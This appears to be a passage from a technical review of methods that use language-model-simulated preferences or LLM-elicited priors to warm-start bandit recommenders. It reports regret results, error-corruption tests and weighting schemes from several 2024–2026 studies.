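The percentage saving in regret shrank as real data accumulated. With GPT-3.5, it was 19.2% after 1,000 real choices, 14.9% after 2,000 and 8.1% after the whole survey. This is partly because total regret keeps growing, so an early saving becomes a smaller share of it. But if regret had grown at a steady rate and all of the saving had come in the first 1,000 choices, the figure would have dropped to about 2% by the end. The pre-trained bandit must therefore have kept choosing better well beyond that point.

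Alamdari and colleagues also tested user descriptions with parts removed. When the descriptions kept the users' answers about COVID-19 and vaccines but left out all personal and demographic details, regret still fell by 14.8%. When they included only those details, it fell by 15.3%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a more effective vaccine. Someone could write those preferences down by hand, but the experiment did not include a handwritten baseline.

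### Corrupting the simulated choices

*Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up whose co-authors include Cao and Wilson. The researchers deliberately corrupted the simulated choices to see how much error the method could tolerate. They replaced a share of the choices with random ones in one set of runs and flipped a share in the other, so that a choice of A became a choice of B. They raised the share in steps of ten percentage points, up to 70%, and averaged each result over ten runs.

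On the vaccine survey with GPT-4o, flipping changed regret as follows. Positive numbers mean that the starting data reduced regret.

| Choices flipped | 1,000 simulated choices | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −5.0% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −19.5% | −32.4% |

The benefit remained when 30% of the simulated choices were flipped, had mostly gone at 40%, and became a loss at 50%. More simulated data increased the gain when the choices were good and the loss when they were bad. With no choices flipped, going from 1,000 to 3,000 choices added about three percentage points, but going from 3,000 to 10,000 added less than one. A designer who doubts the language model therefore loses little by generating less data, and could also give that data less weight, as *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations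 for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) does.

The thresholds include only the errors that Bayley and colleagues added to the language model's own mistakes. If the model's simulated choices matched those of real people 65% of the time, flipping 30% of them would lower the match to 56%, and data only slightly more accurate than a coin toss would still have been useful.

Random replacement did less harm. The benefit of pre-training shrank gradually, and even at 70% replacement, the pre-trained bandit did about as well as one without starting data, or better.

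### Why flipping does more damage than random answers

Suppose 60% of people prefer option A to option B, and the language model simulates this correctly. Out of 10,000 simulated choices, 6,000 are for A and 4,000 for B, a lead of 2,000. The two kinds of damage change A's lead as follows:

| Share damaged | A's lead after random replacement | A's lead after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 |
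| 30% | 1,400 | 800 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 70% | 600 | −800 |
| 100% | 0 | −2,000 |

A random replacement matches the original choice half the time, while a flip always reverses it. If $p$ is the share of choices damaged, random replacement multiplies the lead by $1-p$ and flipping multiplies it by $1-2p$, so flipping more than 50% of choices makes the data favour the wrong option. Every 100 choices by real people give A a net gain of only 20 votes, so the bandit would need 4,000 real choices to erase the deficit of 800.

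This also means the two sets of runs covered different ranges. With two options, replacing 70% of the choices at random is about as harmful as flipping 35%, and the data still helped at that level of flipping. Replacing all of them would be equivalent to flipping half, which increased regret. The experiments therefore do not show that random data is harmless regardless of the amount.

Simulated data that favours neither option on average can still do harm, because 10,000 coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly. A chance lead of about 100 is typical, and if it favours B, the bandit needs 500 real choices to cancel it. A real task has many features, and the bandit can start with a chance error like this in each one.

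Bayley and colleagues model systematic bias by flipping choices at random, but this is a fairly mild form of bias when fewer than 50% are flipped. In a linear model, it shrinks all the learned weights by roughly the same factor, so the options stay in the same order. A language model's real mistakes are more likely to concentrate on particular attributes. If it always got efficacy right but reversed people's preferences about country of origin, perhaps only 10% of its choices would be wrong. The bandit would still learn the wrong weight for origin, with low uncertainty, so a low overall error rate can hide this kind of mistake.

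### When the language model misjudges people

Bayley and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more conjoint surveys. In one, 1,714 American adults chose which of two hypothetical immigrants to admit. In the other, about 2,100 chose between holiday destinations in the United States, described by travel time, temperature, recent news and other attributes. The table shows the change in regret with 10,000 undamaged simulated choices.

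| Language model | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | −1.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.1% | 0.2% | −2.5% |

The gains were large only for vaccines. On immigration, none of the four results differed clearly from zero, so flipping had hardly any benefit to remove. The 30% to 40% threshold therefore applies only to the vaccine survey, and even there it depended on the model. With Qwen 3 and 10,000 simulated choices, flipping 30% was enough to eliminate the gain.

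One likely reason is that most people agree on what makes a vaccine good, while choices about immigrants and holidays depend more on personal values and tastes. Bayley and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that much of the benefit on the vaccine survey remained without personal details.

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, looked more closely at how simulated respondents differ from real ones. They repeated six published conjoint studies from political science, including the same immigration survey, with five language models. Each simulated respondent had the demographic details of one real person and saw the same pairs as that person. The models often came close to the overall popularity of each attribute and sometimes got the direction of its effect right, but they did poorly at predicting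 individual choices, effect sizes and differences between groups. Results also varied between models.

A bandit that personalises its recommendations needs the things the models got wrong. Hung and colleagues add that the models may have seen the published results during training, so their success on overall patterns could be partly recall. The study also used affordable models rather than the most capable ones, so it is unclear how well today's strongest models would do.

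To predict when simulated choices will help, Bayley and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the simulated choices, $\theta_0$, and another to the real ones, $\theta_{\text{real}}$, and measured the distance between them:

$$\hat B_0=\sqrt{(\theta_0-\theta_{\text{real}})^\top A_0\,(\theta_0-\theta_{\text{real}})}.$$

Here $A_0$ records how thoroughly the simulated data covers each feature. An error counts for more where the data is plentiful, because the bandit will be more confident there. The paper's theory gives an upper limit on regret that rises with this distance. Starting data lowers the limit if it leaves the bandit closer to people's true preferences than starting from zero would.

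On all three surveys, ranking the four language models by this distance gave the same order as ranking them by how much they reduced regret. Such a match would be very unlikely by chance, although the differences on immigration were tiny. The distance is less useful for comparing tasks. It was lower for travel (27–29) than for vaccines (44–62), yet the gains on travel were smaller. Calculating it also requires real answers, which a new system doesn't have. A small pilot survey might be enough for a rough estimate, but Bayley and colleagues did not test how small it could be.

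Simulated preferences can also change when a company updates its model. Regret on the immigration survey fell by 13.0% with 1,000 simulated choices from the version of GPT-3.5 available in early 2025, but by 0.9% with the version from that autumn. On the vaccine survey, the reduction shrank from 17.6% to 7.2%. The paper reports no change for vaccines with 10,000 choices, but the results it gives for the two versions are identical, including the margins of error, so one set was probably copied from the other.

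Researchers have also built simulated preference datasets for language model training, including AlpacaFarm, PERSONA and PersonalLLM. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) lists these as related work, but its own method, CODuel, uses earlier users' real choices to learn which kinds of preferences are common. It takes this as its starting assumption for each new user. That avoids a language model's misjudgements, but the first users still face a cold start.

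### A test with live users

The experiments so far replayed old surveys or used simulated donors. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on NAVER WEBTOON, an online comics platform. The platform shows people other readers' comments to interest them in a comic, and the bandit has to pick comments people will click on.

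GPT-4.1 predicts each comment's click rate from its text, and the prediction enters the bandit's data as 40 imaginary showings. A predicted rate of 30% becomes 12 clicks and 28 showings without a click. The bandit then adds real clicks to these counts separately for each of eight user groups, defined by gender and age.

Lee, Kang and colleagues compared two versions of these predictions with a bandit that had none. One version adjusted for how men and women might respond to a comment, and the other for how well the comment conveyed what was distinctive about the comic. The predictions helped most when feedback was sparse, and the gains were largest after a comment had collected a little real feedback. The effects varied considerably between the eight groups, as one might expect from the trouble Hung and colleagues found with subgroups.

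The uninformed bandit started with an expected click rate of 50% for every comment, while GPT-4.1's instructions gave 10–30% as the typical range. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a more realistic average rather than from information about which comments were better. Testing a bandit that started every comment at, say, 20% would have separated these effects.

### Preferences that change over time

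A bandit can face something like a new cold start whenever users' tastes shift. One remedy is to discard the old data periodically and start again from zero. A 2026 system for streaming recommendation, where new interactions arrive continuously, is designed to avoid starting from zero. It divides the week into 35 periods, five a day, and a neural network generates separate preference weights for each one. Before launch, Llama 3.1 8B reads each user's profile, history and a list of candidate items, and picks the items the user would probably choose at a given time. The bandit and the network train on these simulated choices first.

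The system's developers tested it on short videos and on visits to places in New York and Tokyo. Over the first 10,000 real recommendations, it earned more reward with the simulated choices than without them on all three datasets. The same data also helped several other bandit algorithms. The system also had lower regret than an algorithm that periodically reset itself to zero and had no simulated data. Because the two differed in both resetting and simulated data, this comparison can't show how much the simulated choices contributed. The developers added simulated data only once, before launch, and the system did not generate more when tastes shifted.

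As with the surveys, a moderate amount of simulated data seems to be enough. In New York, the system earned 8.36 times as much reward as a random strategy when given 10,000 simulated interactions and 8.47 times as much when given all 48,735. That difference is smaller than the normal variation between runs.

The tests suited the system's assumption that tastes follow a weekly cycle. For the video dataset, the developers created 16 weeks of data by sampling repeatedly from a single week, so the weekly pattern never changed. A sudden change of taste would be harder for the system to handle, because the simulated choices would then describe preferences that users no longer had. The developers' mathematical guarantee shows that simulated data cannot make the bandit more uncertain, but it does not account for simulated choices that are wrong.

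## Deciding how much weight the starting information gets

A bandit trained on simulated choices treats each one as if a real person had made it. On a vaccine survey, it therefore lost most of its head start when researchers flipped 40% of those choices. A designer who doesn't know the error rate in advance can still limit the damage by deciding how much weight the starting information gets relative to real choices, and how quickly that weight shrinks as real choices come in.

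Bayesian statistics offers a standard way to set this weight. The system starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over a user's possible preferences before it has seen any of their choices, and updates it with those choices to get the posterior. The prior's mean is the best initial guess, and its spread determines how far a single choice can move that guess.

### Asking for trade-offs

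Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a language model to supply the prior's mean. Their choice model, the multinomial logit, extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. If option $j$ has features $x_j$ and the user's preferences are a list of coefficients $\beta$, the user picks $j$ with probability

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{x_j\cdot\beta}}{\sum_l e^{x_l\cdot\beta}}.$$

The coefficients have no natural units, so a language model has little basis for estimating them directly. Arcanjo and colleagues instead have it estimate quantities that do have units, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. It also estimates how much extra the traveller would pay to go by train or car instead of Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line, if time and cost were the same. A program converts the answers into coefficients. If an extra franc lowers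 an option's value by $c$ and the traveller would pay $V$ francs to save an hour, an extra minute lowers it by $cV/60$. For credit cards, whose terms are disguised in the public data, the language model rates each feature from −100 to 100 instead.

These answers fix the coefficients relative to one another but not their overall size, which determines how reliably a person picks the option they like more. Arcanjo and colleagues set the size by convention, so that when options have a price, a one-standard-deviation rise in price lowers an option's value by 1. They then give every coefficient a standard deviation of 1, which they chose using 100 Swissmetro travellers outside the test set.

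### One update with numbers

Suppose prices in a travel survey have a standard deviation of 50 francs and journey times have a standard deviation of one hour. According to the language model's output, a traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, so a saved hour is worth $30/50=0.6$ standard deviations of price. The prior for this value, $w$, therefore has a mean of 0.6, and its standard deviation is set to 1, or 50 francs. Fixing the price coefficient at −1 leaves $w$ as the only unknown.

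The traveller can now pay 40 francs more to arrive an hour earlier. The faster option leads by $w-0.8$, so at $w=0.6$ the model gives it a 45% chance. The traveller takes it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of $w$ by the probability that such a traveller would have made this choice:

$$p(w\mid\text{choice})\propto p(\text{choice}\mid w)\,p(w).$$

| Value of an hour | Prior (peak = 1) | Chance of paying | Product |
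|---|---|---|---|
| −20 francs | 0.61 | 23% | 0.14 |
| 30 francs | 1.00 | 45% | 0.45 |
| 80 francs | 0.61 | 69% | 0.42 |

Before the choice, 80 francs was as plausible as −20, which would mean paying to travel for longer. Afterwards, 80 is three times as plausible as −20. Over all possible values, the mean rises from 30 to about 52 francs, and the standard deviation falls from 50 to about 45. Real choices change a wide prior faster than a narrow one. If the prior's standard deviation had been 10 francs, the same choice would have raised the mean only to about 31.

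### Results on seven datasets

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on 100 users from each of seven public datasets, with Qwen3-32B as the language model. The London dataset contains real trips, and the other six contain hypothetical choices from surveys. The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choice before seeing any of that user's other choices.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit | Language model alone | Agentic-Priors | Population data | Survey of equal value |
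|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 26% | 69% | 57% | 63% | 70% | 10 users |
| London trips | 22% | 23% | 44% | 62% | 78% | 18 |
| New cars, US | 34% | 49% | 48% | 52% | 64% | 7 |
| New cars, China | 36% | 46% | 42% | 44% | 50% | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 49% | 41% | 49% | 54% | 66% | 18 |
| Beer | 35% | 27% | 48% | 48% | 54% | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 56% | 63% | 75% | 12 |

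The uninformed prior has the same spread but a mean of zero for every coefficient. Agentic-Priors beat it by 5 to 40 percentage points, and the difference was significant on all seven datasets. The two largest gains, about 37 points on Swissmetro and 40 on the London trips, are partly due to a weak baseline. On both datasets, the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing, which would be right 35% of the time on Swissmetro and 25% on the London trips. Compared with guessing, the gains are about 28 and 37 points.

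AutoElicit, a method from 2025, prompts a language model directly for the mean and standard deviation of every coefficient, using 100 paraphrased prompts, and pools the answers. Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on the London trips, electric cars and beer, and significantly less accurate on Swissmetro. The other three comparisons were inconclusive. AutoElicit does not elicit intercepts, which include a traveller's general liking for driving over walking, and this may explain part of its poor result in London.

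The "language model alone" column shows results when the same model predicted each choice directly from the same information about the user. This was up to 18 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors and never significantly more accurate. When both methods also used the user's earlier choices, the language model alone fell further behind on four datasets. Updating a prior therefore seems to make better use of those choices than putting them in a prompt.

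Without details about the user, accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on Swissmetro, the London trips and beer, rose by 3 points on credit cards, and did not change significantly on the rest.

The last two columns of the table show the relative size of the gains. Population data means a prior fitted to the choices of other people in the same dataset, usually several hundred or more. Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted such priors to small random surveys to find how many people a survey needed to outperform the language model. Judged by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, the language model's prior matched a survey of between about 6 and 40 users. Judged by accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about six users on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65 but very uncertain. Surveying 50 people, where possible, is therefore probably better than using the language model's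 prior.

### The mean matters first, then the spread

To find out whether population data improves the prior's mean or its spread, Arcanjo and colleagues swapped the spreads of the two priors. Before the system had seen any choices, giving the language model's mean the population's spread changed accuracy by at most 2 points. On the London trips, for example, accuracy went from 62% to 61%, while the population's mean with the simple spread reached 72%. The initial gap therefore comes from the language model's guesses about what people want, rather than from how much weight the system gives those guesses.

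The prior's spread affects accuracy once there are choices to learn from. After 11 credit card choices, a prior using the language model's mean reached 71% accuracy with the model's own simple spread and 78% with the population's spread, about the same as the full population prior. A survey shows which tastes vary most between people and which tend to go together, so one choice can inform several coefficients.

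Asking the language model for the spread did not work. On Swissmetro, its stated ranges had to be made about 16 times wider before the system learned as fast as it did with the simple prior. Using the variation between eight repeated answers gave a better start (70% accuracy against 63%) but made the system slow to revise its probabilities. After six choices, its accuracy was about the same as with the simple prior, but its log-loss was higher (0.765 against 0.624). Repeated answers mostly measure variation in the language model's wording, which has little to do with differences between travellers.

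Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found the same problem in ordinary regression, which predicts a number such as a house price. A language model's 95% ranges contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the task. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because the answers' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. A system that counts repeated answers as independent evidence will therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

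Their alternative is to let real data set the width. The best-fitting variance for the prior satisfies

$$\tau^2=\frac{\lVert\hat\beta-\mu\rVert^2}{\gamma},$$

where $\mu$ is the language model's guess, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate after combining that guess with the data, and $\gamma$ is roughly the number of coefficients that the data can determine. If the data pulls the estimate far from the guess, the prior widens and the guess loses influence. In a test where the true coefficients were random, so that the language model could only be wrong, this cut the harm to about a quarter, compared with a standard prior centred on zero. On three problems where the guess was good, the language model's own width predicted slightly better, by 0.5–2.5%.

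Zou and Liu tried a yes-or-no rule that accepts the language model's prior if it lies close enough to a rough estimate from the data, and otherwise ignores it. On an air-quality problem, the rule accepted the prior every time, although its predictions were 17.5% worse than those of the best prior centred on zero. A mixture of the language model's prior and a default one, weighted by how well each explains the data, was safer. On the outside test problems, the mixture's relative regret (a separate measure of loss) stayed within 7.5%, while the yes-or-no rule's reached 13.9%. All these corrections need data, so a system serving its first user has to borrow the prior's width from another task, as Arcanjo and colleagues did.

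### Modelling whoever made the comparisons: warmPref-PS

When the starting information is a set of comparisons, its weight can depend on the competence of the person or model that made them. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called warmPref-PS. The method was designed with human raters in mind, but the rater could also be a language model.

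Suppose the true average reward of an option with features $a$ is $a\cdot\theta$. The rater doesn't know $\theta$ and judges by a personal version of it, $\vartheta$:

$$\vartheta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\theta,\tfrac{1}{\lambda^2}I\right),\qquad P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(a-b)\cdot\vartheta}}.$$

$\beta$ measures how deliberate the rater is. At $\beta=0$, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. If the rater values $a$ at 0.2 more than $b$, the chance of choosing $a$ is 73% at $\beta=5$ and 88% at $\beta=10$. $\lambda$ measures how knowledgeable the rater is. A rater with a low $\lambda$ may give perfectly consistent answers that reflect the wrong values.

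More comparisons can make up for a low $\beta$, because random errors cancel out, but not for a low $\lambda$, because even an unlimited number of comparisons reveals only $\vartheta$. At $\lambda=2$, the starting data can never give more information about one coefficient than four real rewards would, if each reward measured that coefficient alone with a noise variance of 1. If a bandit instead treats simulated choices as real, their weight can grow without limit as more are added.

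After the comparisons, the system tries options and receives numerical rewards $R_s$ for the options $A_s$ it picks. It estimates $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ together by minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_s(R_s-A_s\cdot\theta)^2-\sum_n\log P(Y_n\mid\vartheta)+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\theta-\vartheta\rVert^2+\text{prior term},$$

where $Y_n$ is the rater's answer to comparison $n$. Real rewards determine $\theta$, starting comparisons determine $\vartheta$, and the third term ties the two together with a strength that depends on the rater's knowledge. Each round, the system adds random noise to the data, repeats the fit, and picks the option that looks best. The noise makes it explore options it is unsure about. Anyone implementing this from the paper should check the signs, since the printed version of the noisy comparison term has a plus where it needs a minus.

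The paper also proves an upper limit on regret. Make a shortlist of every option that won at least one starting comparison or never appeared in one. Let $f_1$ be a limit on the probability that the best option is missing from the shortlist, and $f_2$ a limit on the shortlist's expected length. With $K$ options and $T$ rounds, the expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{T f_2\left(\ln f_2+f_1\ln\frac{K}{f_1}\right)}+2\sqrt{2\ln K}\;T f_1.$$

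With 10 options, 100 rounds and almost no risk of missing the best option ($f_1=1/T$), the limit on regret is about 53 for a shortlist of all ten options and about 7 for a shortlist of one. Good starting data can therefore greatly lower this limit, but only if the rater is very decisive (high $\beta$). At $\beta=10$, the standard setting in the paper's experiments, the formula for $f_2$, the limit on the shortlist's length, gives 10, so the theorem's regret limit is no lower than for all ten options. With these numbers of options and rounds, $f_2$ drops below 10 only when $\beta$ exceeds about 25.

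The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. In simulations with 10 options, as few as five starting comparisons from a rater with $\beta=5$ reduced regret by 25–50%. Even when Agnihotri and colleagues gave the method the wrong values of $\beta$ or $\lambda$, it still beat one without starting data. However, all the data was synthetic, and each result is an average of only five runs.

In its basic form, warmPref-PS takes the rater's competence as given. In one test, Agnihotri and colleagues instead estimated $\beta$ from the starting comparisons, which lowered performance somewhat but still beat having no starting data. They did not estimate $\lambda$, which would be hard to estimate from the starting comparisons alone because a rater who is consistently wrong looks just like one who is consistently right. Estimating it would take some real responses. For language models, $\lambda$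 matters more than $\beta$ because their mistakes about people tend to be systematic. A successor, *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to raters of limited competence who compare whole trajectories. It beat existing methods in simulations and on image generation.

### Letting prediction errors set the weight

A system can also check the language model's predictions against real responses as it runs. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* describes a bandit that queries GPT-4o-mini in every round. The language model predicts the user's response to the chosen option before the bandit receives it. It also predicts the rewards of the options the bandit did not choose, and the bandit adds these predictions to its data as fractional observations. A prediction with a weight of 0.1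 counts for a tenth of a real response.

The weight in round $t$ depends on $e_t$, the squared error of the prediction for the chosen option:

$$E_t=0.95\,E_{t-1}+0.05\,e_t,\qquad w_t=w_0\,e^{-\eta E_t}.$$

$E_t$ is a running average of recent errors, $w_0$ is the maximum weight, and $\eta$ sets how strongly errors reduce the weight. With $w_0=0.3$ and $\eta=10$, the values in the experiment, an average error of 0.06 gives a weight of $0.3\times e^{-0.6}\approx0.16$.

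The main test used news recommendation, with five candidate articles per user. Regret here is roughly the number of clicks the bandit missed in 100 rounds.

| Version | Weight of predictions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0 | 32 |
| Generic prompt | 0.1 throughout | 35 |
| Prompt about clicks | 0.1 throughout | 26 |
| Prompt about clicks, weight set by error | at most 0.3 | 33 |

With the generic prompt, the language model estimated what reward each unchosen article would have produced. The other prompt included the user's recent reading, and the model estimated how likely the user was to click each article. Changing only the prompt turned a small loss into a 19% gain, and the better prompt used less than half as much text.

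On a second task, deciding which mushrooms to eat, the generic prompt raised regret from 265 to 295, and adding descriptions of the mushrooms to the prompt raised it to 365. The penalty for eating a poisonous mushroom was 35 points, and the language model's predictions for the same option kept switching between −35 and +5. The study did not include a plain question such as whether the mushroom is safe to eat.

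These results come from a single run of each version. Only about 38% of the news rounds contained an article the user would click, so picking at random would miss about 30 clicks. The bandit without a language model had learned nothing useful by round 100. A difference of six clicks is suggestive, but differences of three or four would be common by chance.

Setting the weight by error removed the gain. The paper's explanation is that the formula pushed the weight below 0.02, leaving a useful language model with almost no influence. The reported errors don't support this. They settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which gives weights of 0.13 to 0.18, more than the constant 0.1 that worked best. A weight of 0.02 would need an average error of about 0.27. If the weight was the problem at all, it may have been too high.

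Squared error is also a poor measure of how well the language model predicts clicks. If a random article has a 7.6% chance of a click, predicting 7.6% every time gives an average squared error of about 0.07. A language model that cannot distinguish the articles a user would prefer could therefore score as well as GPT-4o-mini did. Measuring how much better the predictions are than a constant guess would be more informative. The formula also depends on the units of reward. A typical error of 5 points on the mushroom task would make the weight practically zero, which might have been the right outcome, but the study did not test it.

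The formula also does not make the language model's influence fade as real data builds up. Each news round adds one real response and four predictions, so at a constant weight of 0.1 the predictions make up $0.4/1.4$, or 29%, of the weighted data no matter how long the bandit runs. The same is true under the error formula if the errors stay level. A schedule such as $w_t=w_0\,\tau/(t+\tau)$, which halves the weight by round $\tau$, would let real responses dominate over time. The paper proposes combining such a schedule with the error formula, but its experiments did not include a schedule.

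### A fixed amount of starting information

If the language model contributes only at the start, its share of the evidence shrinks automatically as real data arrive. *LLM-PriorCB*, presented at ICML in 2026, has a language model estimate rewards from written descriptions before launch and uses the estimates to set a prior for each option. After that, the bandit learns only from real rewards. The paper proves that a worse prior raises the upper bound on regret, but that average regret per round still tends to zero. On film recommendation and a benchmark for AI assistants, the method had lower regret than an uninformed bandit, a bandit trained on simulated choices, and a language model that made the choices itself.

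In a live test on NAVER WEBTOON, Lee, Kang and colleagues counted each prediction as 40 imaginary showings, so after $n$ real showings it has a weight of about $40/(40+n)$. They chose 40 because three-quarters of comments got no more than about that many showings in a week. A typical comment got 12, so the prediction keeps 77% of the weight.

In practice, the prediction had more influence than this suggests. Showings were counted separately for each of the eight user groups, so 40 showings spread evenly gave each group only five, and the prediction kept 89% of the weight. The counts also covered only the past seven days, so a comment that got a few showings every week never built up enough real data to outweigh the prediction, however long it stayed on the site.

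| Earlier showings of the comment | Clicks, prediction adjusted for gender | Clicks, prediction adjusted for content |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | +9.5% | +7.8% |
| 200 or more | +3.1% | −4.2% |
| All | +1.5% (not significant) | −5.7% |

All changes are relative to a bandit without predictions, and about 595,000 users saw each version. For comments with fewer than ten earlier showings, neither version made a significant difference. The content version helped while comments were new and did harm later, as one would expect if its predictions kept their influence for too long. Slightly more of the people who clicked went on to read the comic with the content version, which may be a benefit, but the difference was not quite significant.

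Both versions received the same 40 imaginary showings, although their predictions were not equally good. When the bandit ran without predictions, comments with higher gender-adjusted scores tended to get more clicks, but content-adjusted scores had no clear relationship with clicks. Lee, Kang and colleagues could have measured this in a short trial before launch and given the content version fewer imaginary showings.
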